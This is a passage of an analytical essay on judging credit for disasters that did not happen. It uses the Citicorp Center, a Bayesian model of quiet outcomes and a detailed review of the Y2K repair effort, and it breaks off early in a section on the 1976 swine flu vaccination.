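# Assigning credit for catastrophes that did not happen

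## What can be inferred when a predicted disaster does not happen

When a predicted disaster does not happen, some people credit the work done to prevent it, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated and the money wasted. People have disagreed in this way about the year 2000 computer bug, epidemic warnings, the ozone layer, reactor safety and nuclear deterrence, and they now disagree about the safety of artificial intelligence. Both sides agree that the disaster did not happen, but that fact alone does little to show which of them is right.

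Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan, is one example. It opened in October 1977 on columns at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. The next summer its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, rechecked the calculations and came to believe that the building could collapse. As Holland reports in *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse*, a 2025 CNN article, LeMessurier found that a wind striking the tower at a corner would raise the stress in half of its diagonal braces by 40%. The builders had also bolted the braces together instead of welding them as he had expected, using four bolts at each joint when he now thought fourteen were necessary. He estimated that a storm strong enough to topple the tower came about once every 50 years, or once every 16 if the device that damped the building's sway lost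 power. Welders worked at night for two months, attaching steel plates over the joints. Halfway through, Hurricane Ella threatened the city but veered away, and the tower still stands.

The story became public in 1995, and teachers of engineering ethics have told it ever since as a catastrophe averted. In 2019, engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published a new analysis, *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues). They used wind-tunnel pressures from a model of similar proportions to compute the forces in a similar building at each instant. Corner winds put about a quarter less demand on the diagonal braces than winds blowing square onto a face. So if the tower was safe in a face wind, it was also safe in a corner wind, and the strengthening "would have been unnecessary",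 according to NIST's *Blown Away*.

The study's conclusion is conditional because it compared wind directions on a stand-in building in open terrain, without the neighbouring towers or a full set of blueprints, and did not check the four-bolt joints. Duthinh, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, later noted that the original wind-tunnel tests of the 1970s had included the surrounding buildings and had also shown larger overturning forces from face winds. Duthinh traced the alarm to LeMessurier, who appears to have simplified a corner wind into two full face winds whose forces peak at the same time, which doubles the load in some braces. The forces from real gusts do not peak together, but the computers of 1978 could not process the full record. Corner winds probably never threatened the tower as LeMessurier feared, though some doubt remains about the joints.

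### Four explanations

For forty years, the fact that the building was still standing was consistent with two opposite explanations. When a predicted disaster does not happen, there are four possible explanations. First, the threat may never have been real, because disaster was impossible or the chance was negligible. This is roughly NIST's view of the corner winds. Second, the threat may have been real, but luck or someone else's action would have prevented the disaster anyway. Kiowa County Press' *We rarely hear about the disasters that were avoided* gives the simplest case, a natural hazard that hits a place where few people live. Third, the effort in question may have stopped a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Fourth, the disaster may not have happened yet but still could, as would have been true of a defective, unrepaired tower after a few calm years.

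To say that an effort averted a disaster is to make a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* gives a standard example: if Suzy hadn't thrown the rock, the bottle wouldn't have shattered. For prevention, the counterfactual is what would have happened without the effort, including how everyone else would have reacted, which people tend to forget. LeMessurier described himself as the only person who knew about the danger. Yet Diane Hartley, a student at Princeton, had already calculated that corner winds produced 42% more stress than face winds and had written a thesis on the tower. If LeMessurier had kept quiet, somebody else might have raised the alarm.

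Nobody can observe what would have happened without an effort, so people who want to measure its effect have to assume a baseline, and baselines are easy to inflate. LeMessurier later wrote that there had been "a 100% probability of total collapse by the end of the century". His own storm estimates do not support this. If each of the 22 hurricane seasons from 1978 to 1999 independently carried a one-in-50 chance of a storm strong enough to topple the tower, the chance of at least one such storm was 36%. At one in 16, which assumes that the damping device loses power every time, the chance was 76%. So even if LeMessurier was right about the flaw, an unrepaired tower had a 24% to 64% chance of reaching the year 2000 intact.

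A better baseline comes from an untreated comparator, which is a country, firm, system or model that faced the same threat without the preventive effort. Citicorp Center had no comparator because there was no second tower with the same bolted joints left unreinforced.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be used to calculate exactly how much the absence of a disaster should change the probability that the threat was real. The calculation uses three numbers: p, the prior probability that the threat is real, before the outcome is known; r, the probability that a real threat leads to disaster if nobody tries to prevent it; and e, the share of those disasters that prevention stops.

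If the threat is not real, quiet is certain. If it is real, disaster gets past the effort with probability r(1 − e), and so

P(quiet | real) = 1 − r(1 − e)

where the upright bar means "given that". Weighting the two cases by their prior probabilities gives the overall chance of quiet:

P(quiet) = (1 − p) + p[1 − r(1 − e)]

Each explanation accounts for some portion of this total, and its portion divided by the total is its probability once the outcome has turned out quiet. For a disaster that the effort averted, the result is

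P(averted | quiet) = p·r·e / P(quiet)

For "never real" the top line is 1 − p, and for "spared for other reasons" it is p(1 − r).

Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real (p = 0.5), a real threat has an 80% chance of ending in disaster if nothing is done (r = 0.8), and the effort to prevent it stops 90% of those disasters (e = 0.9). In 1,000 such cases, the threat is not real in 500. Of the other 500, 100 would not have ended in disaster anyway, the effort prevents disaster in 360, and disaster still happens in 40. That leaves 960 cases without a disaster. The threat was not real in 52% of them, a real threat would not have led to disaster anyway in 10%, and the effort prevented a disaster in 37.5%.

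When no disaster happens, the probability that the threat was real falls from 50% to 48%. The same outcome would have been far more informative without any prevention effort, because 400 of the thousand situations would have ended in disaster and only 100 of the remaining 600 would have contained a real threat. The probability would then have fallen to 17%. The table keeps p and r fixed and varies only the quality of the prevention.

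| Share of disasters the effort stops (e) | Never real | Spared for other reasons | Averted | Threat real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The more effective the prevention, the less anyone can learn from the absence of a disaster about whether the threat was real. If prevention is perfect, no disaster will happen either way, so its absence doesn't change the probability that the threat was real.

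This also explains why quiet outcomes rarely end an argument. Suppose a sceptic starts at p = 0.1 and a believer at p = 0.9, and they agree about r and e. After the quiet outcome, the sceptic puts the probability of a real threat at 0.093 and the believer at 0.892. The sceptic thinks there is a 7% chance that the effort averted a disaster, and the believer thinks 70%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree almost as much as before about whether the threat was real.

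The formulas have no separate term for a postponed disaster. In them, r is the chance of disaster within a fixed period. A real threat that would strike only after that period falls under 1 − r, together with threats permanently ended by luck, so the choice of period matters. Suppose someone in 1978 had put the probability that LeMessurier's flaw was real at 50%, and nobody had repaired the tower. If a fatal storm came once in 50 years on average, 22 quiet seasons would have lowered that probability only to 39%, and one quiet season would have lowered it to 49.5%.

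### Two things to give credit for

Preventive work can earn credit for stopping a disaster that would have happened or for lowering the probability of one, and it can do the second without doing the first. In the worked example, on the evidence available beforehand, the effort cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 4% in each of the thousand situations, but it stops a disaster in only 360 of them.

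In NPR's *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem describes how countries hit by the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami taught people on the coast to run to the hills when the water recedes. After a later undersea earthquake, the alarms went off and people ran, but no tsunami came. Kayyem calls this a success because far fewer people would have died if one had. The warning system had made everybody on that coast safer, although it saved no lives that day.

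Citicorp Center is a harder case because the threat may have been an error. One can give LeMessurier credit ex ante, judging by what people knew before the outcome, because the welding lowered a risk that a competent engineer had calculated with the tools he had. One can still withhold credit ex post, judging after the outcome and forty years of progress in wind engineering, because the welding probably prevented nothing. But ex ante credit should depend on how sound the risk estimate was, or anyone could earn it by exaggerating a danger. Even that credit is open to doubt here. Duthinh finds the decision surprising, since LeMessurier had consulted Alan Davenport, a wind engineer who had developed methods for handling the randomness of gusts.

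*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) draws a closely related distinction in statistics, between what an action is likely to do and whether it brought about a particular result. Its example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The court asked whether the drug can cause diabetes at all, and then whether it had done so in two test cases. It thought the general claim arguable only for the highest dose, and it found the individual claims unproven. The individual question is difficult because even a complete record of events may not settle it. Everyone may know that a woman took the drug and that she fell ill, and still not know whether the drug caused her illness.

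*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the "probability of necessity" as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both did occur. When the action is a preventive effort and the outcome is the absence of a disaster, this is the probability that the effort averted the disaster, or P(averted | quiet). *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), which credits the measure to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stresses that it concerns only people who received the treatment and then experienced the effect. No trial can show what would have happened to those same people without the treatment.

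Dawid and Musio argue that data can narrow the probability that a disaster was averted to an interval, but that even excellent data cannot in general give its exact value. Suppose a thousand protected situations produce 40 disasters and a thousand comparable unprotected ones produce 400. If the protective work never causes a disaster, it prevented 360, which is 37.5% of the 960 quiet outcomes. If it caused all 40, it must have prevented all 400 that would otherwise have happened, which is 41.7%. The counts are consistent with both. The formula for P(averted | quiet) relies on the first assumption, which needs justification when the prevention has dangers of its own, as some medicines do.

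### The preparedness paradox and the self-defeating prophecy

The phrase "preparedness paradox" goes back at least to July 1949, when General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional hearing about something else: too much military spending could bankrupt the country, and too little would leave the army unready. The phrase came back into use during the COVID-19 pandemic with its present meaning, which Kayyem explained on NPR. The more people prepare, the less damage follows, and the less damage follows, the more they wonder why they bothered. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*, a post on an economics blog, makes the same point about whoever gave the warning: the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give afterwards. The captain of the Titanic gets the blame for hitting the iceberg, and the post asks how much praise he would have had for missing it. (How people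 do in fact reward prevention is a separate, empirical matter.)

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people act on it. Jonah announced the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants mended their ways, and the city survived. The sociologist Robert Merton established the idea in social science as the "suicidal prophecy", first in a 1936 article and then in a footnote to a much better-known essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* is mainly about the reverse case, in which a false rumour that a sound bank is failing sets off the run that ruins it. Merton noticed that whoever started the rumour will cite the ruin as proof of having been right from the start. Critics of a self-defeating warning can make a similar mistake by citing the absence of the disaster as proof that the warning was wrong.

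A self-defeating prophecy concerns what happens, while the preparedness paradox concerns what people conclude afterwards. Neither idea can show that a particular warning was sound. Anyone who calls a case an instance of the preparedness paradox has already assumed that the preparation worked, and someone whose warning was false could make the same claim after the same uneventful outcome.

Kayyem infers from the uneventful January 1 that the year 2000 bug repairs worked. Marginal Revolution mentions a critic who called the ozone warnings of the 1980s exaggerated because the predicted disaster never came. Both make the same mistake of picking one explanation for the absence of a disaster when the others fit it equally well. The first inference assumes that the threat was real and would have struck, which implicitly sets p and r close to 1. The second sets e to zero, as though nobody had acted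 to prevent the disaster. In the worked example, this lowers the probability of a real threat from 50% to 17%, when the correct figure is 48%. Either conclusion may still be true, but that depends on facts about computers or the atmosphere that the absence of a disaster does not reveal.

The absence of a predicted disaster is evidence against only one possibility, that the threat was serious and imminent and prevention was weak. The other explanations are that the threat was weak, that prevention was strong, or both, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

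### Evidence other than the outcome

Useful evidence bears directly on p, r or e. One source is a test that removes the safeguard where failure does no harm, for example by running a copy of an unrepaired computer system or switching off an AI model's filters in a laboratory. Such a test can show both whether the threat is real and how often it leads to failure. Its results may not carry over to the world outside the laboratory, where other defences may catch the failure or other people may make it worse.

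One way to judge whether precautions prevented a disaster is to look at a similar case that lacked them. Kayyem compares two Japanese nuclear plants struck by the same earthquake and tsunami in 2011. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre, but its operators had prepared to shut down safely, and it avoided the meltdown that occurred at Fukushima. The comparison makes it hard to maintain that the threat was never real, but it is weaker evidence of how much the preparations achieved, because the plants differed in other ways too. Such comparisons can also be distorted by spillover, which is protection that reaches those who took no precautions. An unvaccinated child in a vaccinated town may stay healthy because others are vaccinated, so using that child as the comparison would underestimate the vaccine's effect.

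Sometimes people understand the mechanism well enough to calculate what would have happened. For forty years, people had learned nothing from the Citicorp tower's survival about whether it had been in danger. Engineers then made progress on the question by calculating the load that a corner wind puts on a brace. Such calculations can also mislead. LeMessurier's alarm came from a calculation of the load on a brace that relied on a bad simplification.

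The last source is the precursor, an event that completes part of the path to a disaster and shows which barriers remained. Precursors are much more common than disasters, so a record of them can be used to estimate how often the remaining barriers would fail. Hurricane Ella was a kind of precursor. It threatened the city when the welding was only about half done, and if LeMessurier was right, the tower was protected from collapse only by the finished welds and the storm's change of course. Engineers had by then fitted gauges to the tower to measure the stress at key points. If Ella had reached Manhattan, the gauges would have recorded how the braces behaved in a real gale, which might have settled the dispute over corner winds in 1978.

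## The year 2000 computer bug

Engineers could come close to testing what the year 2000 computer bug, usually called Y2K, would have done without repairs. The predicted disaster depended on a date, so anyone in charge of a computer could set its clock forward and watch what happened. A similar test of the Citicorp tower would have meant building a second one without the repairs and waiting for a storm. Countries and firms also made very different efforts to prepare for Y2K, so their results could be compared. The evidence is therefore better than for most disasters that did not happen, but people still disagree. Those who repaired large systems believe they averted a disaster, while sceptics believe most of the money was wasted, and each side is right about some of the systems.

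### How two-digit years cause errors

In the 1960s storage was expensive, so programmers left the century out of dates, and they kept doing so after storage became cheaper. Thomas (2017), a former Y2K consultant, describes the resulting problem in the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* Many systems stored a date as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, so the last day of 1999 was 991231 and the next day was 000101. Within one century a later date is always a larger number, so a program can sort records or check whether a card has expired by comparing numbers. When the dates fall in different centuries, the comparison gives the wrong answer. Records from 2000 go to the front of the file, and a card that expires in 2000 looks as if it expired long ago.

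Subtraction with two-digit years also goes wrong. In 1992 Mary Bandar, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, because 92 minus 88 is 4. In January 2000 a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years, which is $2.50 a day for 36,500 days. A related fault made some personal computers jump back to a date in 1980. Other errors arose because some programmers knew that century years are not leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400, such as 2000.

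Repair began with an inventory, which many firms had never made. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Programmers then had three options. They could expand every year to four digits, which was the most reliable method but meant changing the data and all connected systems together. They could replace the whole system. Or they could use "windowing", which left the data alone and added a rule for inferring the century. A program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but it only postponed the fault, because a program with that rule reads 2020 as 1920.

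Nobody knows what all this cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives a figure of about $100 billion for the United States, including roughly $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. It also lists estimates of $134 billion from the market research firm IDC and $150 to $225 billion from the consultancy Gartner. Worldwide estimates usually range from $300 to $500 billion, which Thomas calls "not well evidenced". The $500 billion figure came from a Newsweek journalist. Firms would have spent some of this money anyway, since many used the deadline as an occasion to replace old equipment.

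### Setting the clocks forward

In mid-1997 Chrysler shut its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system locked up, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in mid-1998, expecting no problems. The reactor's computers could not recognise the date, and they shut the reactor down. When Hawaii's electric utility tested its system, "it just stopped working", an analyst there said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug*.

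One US state left three computers unrepaired when the real date changed to 2000. According to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer from early 2000, all three shut down. If unrepaired machines of that kind failed only 37% of the time, all three would fail about one time in twenty, so the true rate was probably higher. But the state ran the test to prove that repairs were necessary, and it may have chosen machines it expected to fail.

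These results rule out the explanation that the threat was never real for the systems tested. They are weaker evidence about how bad things would have been. Shutdown is a reactor's safest condition, and Europhysics News (1999) quotes the North American body responsible for electric reliability as saying that no nuclear facility had found a Y2K fault that would have stopped its safety systems from shutting the plant down. Chrysler would have lost production until someone opened the doors. In the terms of the worked example, the tests put p, the probability that the threat is real, close to 1 for these systems, but they do not settle r, the probability that a real threat ends in disaster.

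Startling test results also get retold more often than dull ones, so it helps to know how many devices were tested in total. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its factory machinery. About 10% of them used dates at all, and 4% of those had faults, which comes to about three devices. Finding those three mattered because Kraft has to stop a production line if it can't be sure the food is properly cooked.

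The same thing happened on a larger scale with embedded chips, the processors built into lifts, pumps and other equipment. The most frightening predictions were about these chips, because nobody could repair them without replacing the equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 the projected failure rate was 2% to 3%. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, the projection based on analysis of test results was 0.001%. A British government campaign estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems, which would mean that the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000. Many of the remaining failures would have been harmless. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes under United Nations auspices, concluded that "failure" in this equipment often meant that managers lost correct information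 while the service kept running.

The Senate committee defends the spending on the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999. That defence is reasonable for money already spent by then, but the estimate for embedded chips in that period was thousands of times too high. Kraft's much lower figure was available by March 1999, so people who kept checking every device after that have a weaker claim to credit than people who repaired payroll software in 1997.

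### The case for waiting

The Australian economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for it was wasted. He thinks most systems could have been left to "fix on failure", which means leaving the software alone and repairing whatever breaks, as people do with ordinary bugs. He makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to run continuously, such as aircraft navigation.

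His main evidence is that people who prepared little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. A British campaign group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the US and Australian governments made plans to withdraw embassy staff from some countries. Little went wrong in any of these places. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened in January with few problems.

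The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which led the American effort, explained the case of the small businesses by saying that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. In surveys taken before the New Year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin replies, correctly, that this describes fix on failure working. The surveys are equally good evidence that the faults were real and common and that ordinary firms could deal with them after they appeared.

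In *Y2K aftermath*, Guenier (2000), the former head of Taskforce 2000, compares the spending to fire insurance and says that firms which did nothing were lucky. Luck could explain why one firm avoided trouble, but not why a whole economy did. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses. If only a tenth of them had done nothing, and each of those had a 10% chance of serious trouble, about 230,000 firms would have been in serious trouble in January 2000. Firms can hide glitches, but they could not have hidden serious trouble on that scale.

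Quiggin also uses the failures seen in 1999 to estimate how many to expect in 2000. Many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would happen in 1999, which implies nearly twice as many in 2000. Quiggin counted no failures of critical systems in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without more repairs.

The quiet of 1999 made a wave of critical failures in 2000 very unlikely, but a handful were still possible. If five or six critical systems had been going to fail independently in 2000, Gartner's proportions would still give about a one in twenty chance of no such failures in 1999. Many of the systems that got through 1999 had also already been repaired. And the inference from 1999 applies only to programs that process future dates. A controller that uses only the current date would work normally until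 midnight on December 31, whether or not accounting software failed in July.

### Whether Italy did nothing

Defenders of the spending answered that the countries Quiggin cites had done more than anyone realised. One claim was that the Italian government spent only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports, citing Gartner, that this figure covered only the running cost of the government's coordinating body.

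A better test is to compare national spending relative to the number of computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center had no count of computers, so it used telephone lines as a rough substitute. Using IDC's estimates for 1999, it calculated spending of about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. On these figures, Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, so it can't be used as an example of a country that did nothing about the bug.

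This comparison understates the gap between American and Italian spending, though, because it covers only 1999, when American firms had already been spending for years and Italy had barely started. IDC's estimate for the whole American effort, $134 billion, comes to about $780 per telephone line. If Italy spent nothing before 1999, the United States spent eight times as much per line. The International Y2K Cooperation Center also found countries that spent far less than Italy, with its index ranging from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Quiggin's argument is therefore stronger for Eastern Europe than for Italy, although Bulgaria probably had less computing per telephone line than Italy did.

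Money spent late also bought more repairs than money spent early. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies, because early starters had paid for tools that found and corrected dates automatically. Suppliers had corrected their products by then, and each correction reached every customer who installed it. Early starters had also found out where the dangerous devices were, so nobody else had to search for them. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and sometimes their neighbours' systems. According to the press report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for overtime support that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy over the New Year.

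The Senate committee adds that many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999, too late for the published assessments to include it, and that others had extra staff standing by or switched to manual operation. It also doubts that countries had as few problems as they reported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, though reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

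One of the committee's explanations is that most of the fixes abroad were clock rollbacks, in which an operator sets the computer to an earlier year. This supports Quiggin's case as much as it weakens it. A rollback postpones the problem, and it would have been pointless if there had been no problem. But it costs almost nothing. If so many organisations could get safely past January 1 that way and make proper repairs later, the deadline was much less frightening than the people selling repairs had suggested.

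How exposed these countries were is also disputed. Quiggin points out that on the standard account the least advanced countries should have suffered most, because they relied on the oldest mainframes and code. But John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, said that most countries outside a few heavy users of technology ran off-the-shelf software and had few old systems to repair, according to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000). Neither offers data on the age of Italian or Bulgarian software. If Koskinen is right, these countries make poor comparisons even where they did nothing, because they faced a smaller threat.

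### What a quiet comparator shows

The worked example can show how much the dispute over Italy matters. With its original numbers (p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and e = 0.9), a quiet outcome left a probability of 0.375 that the effort had averted a disaster. Now suppose that a comparator faced the same threat and also stayed quiet. If the threat is not real, the comparator is certain to stay quiet. If the threat is real, call the chance that it stays quiet q:

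q = 1 − r(1 − s)

where s is the share of its failures that spillover stops. If the two outcomes are independent once it is settled whether the threat is real, then

P(averted | both quiet) = p·r·e·q / {(1 − p) + p[1 − r(1 − e)]q}

For a completely untreated comparator, s is 0 and q is 0.2. Of the 960 quiet cases in the original thousand, 592 remain: all 500 in which the threat was not real, 20 of the 100 in which a real threat would not have struck even without the effort, and 72 of the 360 averted disasters. The probability that the effort averted a disaster is therefore 72 out of 592, or 0.12. If spillover stopped 60% of the comparator's failures, q rises to 0.68 and the probability rises to 0.30.

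| Evidence | Never real | Spared for other reasons | Averted | Threat real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet outcome alone | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| Comparator also quiet, wholly untreated | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Comparator also quiet, spillover stopped 60% of its failures | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

So if a country made no repairs and had few failures, that is strong evidence that the repairs prevented little, but the evidence is weak if repairs made elsewhere also protected that country. The 60% figure is only an illustration, because nobody measured this spillover.

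The assumption that countries' outcomes are independent also favours the repairers. Two countries may run the same program on the same machines, and in the extreme case both would have had the same outcome without repairs. If one of them made no repairs at all and had no disaster, the other would have been fine without its repairs, and the probability that those repairs averted a disaster falls to zero.

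Spillover also raises the question of whose effort is being judged. Quiggin asks why Australia, which officially spent A$12 billion, should not have copied Italy if Italy could rely on other people's work. Without Australia's spending, the Americans would still have developed the tools and the suppliers would still have corrected their products, so much of Australia's money bought very little. But if nobody had spent anything, there would have been no tools or corrections to borrow. Spillover is therefore a good defence of the countries and firms that started first, but it does little to justify spending by those that could have waited a year and paid far less.

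### Failures that got through

Hundreds of systems did fail in January 2000, mostly in trivial ways. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900. On New Year's morning, the display showing the position of the control rods failed at the Fukushima Number 2 nuclear plant, a sister of the plant that melted down in 2011, because a clock had jumped to 2036. Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* reports that operators read the positions from another computer until engineers reset the clock. This supports Quiggin's observation that engineers usually provide an independent backup for systems that must not fail.

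A failure in British hospitals is harder for him to explain away. Nine hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to assess pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. Thomas reports that the system worked perfectly for a decade until January 2000, when it began to get the women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the syndrome.

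Fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure. Everyone notices a dead screen or a bill for $91,250, but a wrong but plausible risk score can go unnoticed for months. Quiggin's exception would probably not have covered this system, because it applies only to systems that must respond continuously, and a laboratory can process its samples in batches. A better exception would also cover any system whose errors look plausible and can hurt people.

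Some failures came from the repairs. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility rushed in a replacement system, could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a rescue by the state government. So the assumption that preventive work never causes a disaster is only roughly true for Y2K.

### Whether firms would waste their own money

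At the last Y2K hearing in the US House of Representatives, Congressman Stephen Horn asked whether the money had been well spent and answered "Of course it was" (Government Executive, *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem*, 2000). He argued that companies with shareholders could not afford to waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their boards would not have let them. Computerworld noted that his subcommittee did not know whether any of the federal money had been wasted and would probably not investigate.

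The argument is weak because by 1997 most boards were not free to decide on the technical merits. Most British audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof of Y2K readiness. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock, which forced customers to buy new models. Directors also risked being sued, which, according to Quiggin, made overspending the safe choice. Doubters inside firms had reason to keep quiet. One IT manager who questioned the spending told Computerworld of being "called on the carpet" for it. Umpleby, a management scholar writing in early 2000, describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but did not tell his superiors because he needed their support to get changes made. Heavy spending under these conditions shows that a board wanted to satisfy its auditors and lawyers, but the board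 may have had no idea whether the computers would fail.

Horn's argument also supports the opposite conclusion. If owners can be trusted with their own money, then the many small businesses that spent nothing also made an informed judgement that the repairs were not worth buying.

By December 1996, the New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year, $30 million Y2K project. The work must have started around 1989, long before auditors or newspapers cared about the problem, so it is hard to attribute to outside pressure. The people who ran the exchange looked at their own systems and decided the fault was worth fixing.

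### Who has been judging

Almost everyone who has judged the Y2K effort had something to lose. Thomas led Y2K services internationally for the consulting arm of Deloitte & Touche. He reports that a single error found on BP's oil platforms justified BP's whole programme, but his source is his own consultants, who had found the error. The Senate committee assessed an effort it had promoted through 35 hearings, and its report has a section on its own contributions. In *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000), a dozen executives and IT professionals said that American companies had not overspent, but they were defending their own side's budgets. Quiggin sold no repairs, but he had published his prediction in 1999 and has a reputation as a successful sceptic to protect.

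Independent evaluation would help, but there has been remarkably little of it. Umpleby describes studies that were to compare organisations before and after the date, and reports that interest collapsed in January 2000 when nothing dramatic happened. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's effort mentions a retrospective evaluation made in 2000 by the General Accounting Office, the auditor of the US Congress, so Slate was too sweeping when it said in 2009 that no government, private or academic body had looked into the matter since the Senate report. The later figures are mostly for costs. Fox Business' *Y2K* cites a 2006 IDC report that Americans spent a further $13 billion on fixing minor problems in 2000 and 2001. That sum cannot show what waiting would have cost, because it covers only the faults left over after $134 billion of preparation. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25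 years after the event, Quiggin still knew of no serious comparison of the costs and benefits of repair with those of fixing on failure.

### The verdict by type of system

Repairs probably averted real failures in critical systems that calculate with dates, such as those for bank payments, welfare benefits, power control and medical laboratories. The evidence includes the clock-forward tests and the harm caused by a fault in PathLAN that was missed. Little dispute remains, since Quiggin now agrees that the effort in such systems succeeded. Most of the disruption it averted would probably have lasted days or weeks. Predictions of social collapse assumed that embedded chips would fail and that failures would spread from one system to the next, but the evidence for both had largely gone by the end of 1999.

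Ordinary office systems had real faults with small consequences. Some repairs were still worth making in advance, because correcting thousands of wrong bills can cost more than correcting the program that prints them. But surveys of companies before the New Year and the experience of small businesses after it suggest that most offices could have waited. Their repairs prevented minor problems and often cost more than those problems would have.

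Devices that never used the date were not at risk. Somebody had to test a sample of factory controllers to learn that nine out of ten were in this group, and that test was worth paying for once. The official effort that went into microwave ovens was much harder to justify, as was the Y2K compliance report that one programmer, commenting on Quiggin's retrospective, remembers filling in for a calculator program.

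Whether the $100 billion was well spent depends on how it was divided among these three groups, which nobody has worked out. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who had served on several Y2K technical committees, told Slate that 80% to 90% of the spending was on target. Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted, but both estimates are guesses.

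## Two epidemic warnings: swine flu in 1976 and Ebola in 2014

Health officials have to judge a new outbreak from its first cases, and their response changes what happens next. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu virus that had already vanished, so the vaccine clearly averted nothing. In 2014, when Ebola cases in West Africa were doubling every few weeks, American officials projected up to 1.4 million cases, but the total stayed far lower. The Ebola threat was certainly real, but it is much harder to determine what stopped it.

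### An outbreak on one army base

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill. Most of those with flu had that winter's ordinary strain, A/Victoria, but laboratories found a different virus in five soldiers, one of whom had died. It resembled a virus that lived in pigs and was related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 13 men who went to hospital or died, and estimates from antibody tests that about 230 recruits caught the virus. The army had estimated 500 at the time. None of the nine patients investigators interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it.

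New flu strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968, and many specialists expected another by about 1979. Any decision to produce a swine flu vaccine also had to be made quickly. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that manufacturers had just finished the next winter's vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to grow it. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency responsible for epidemics, and Millar ran its vaccination programme. On March 10 the CDC's expert committee agreed that production should go ahead, and two weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everybody in the country.

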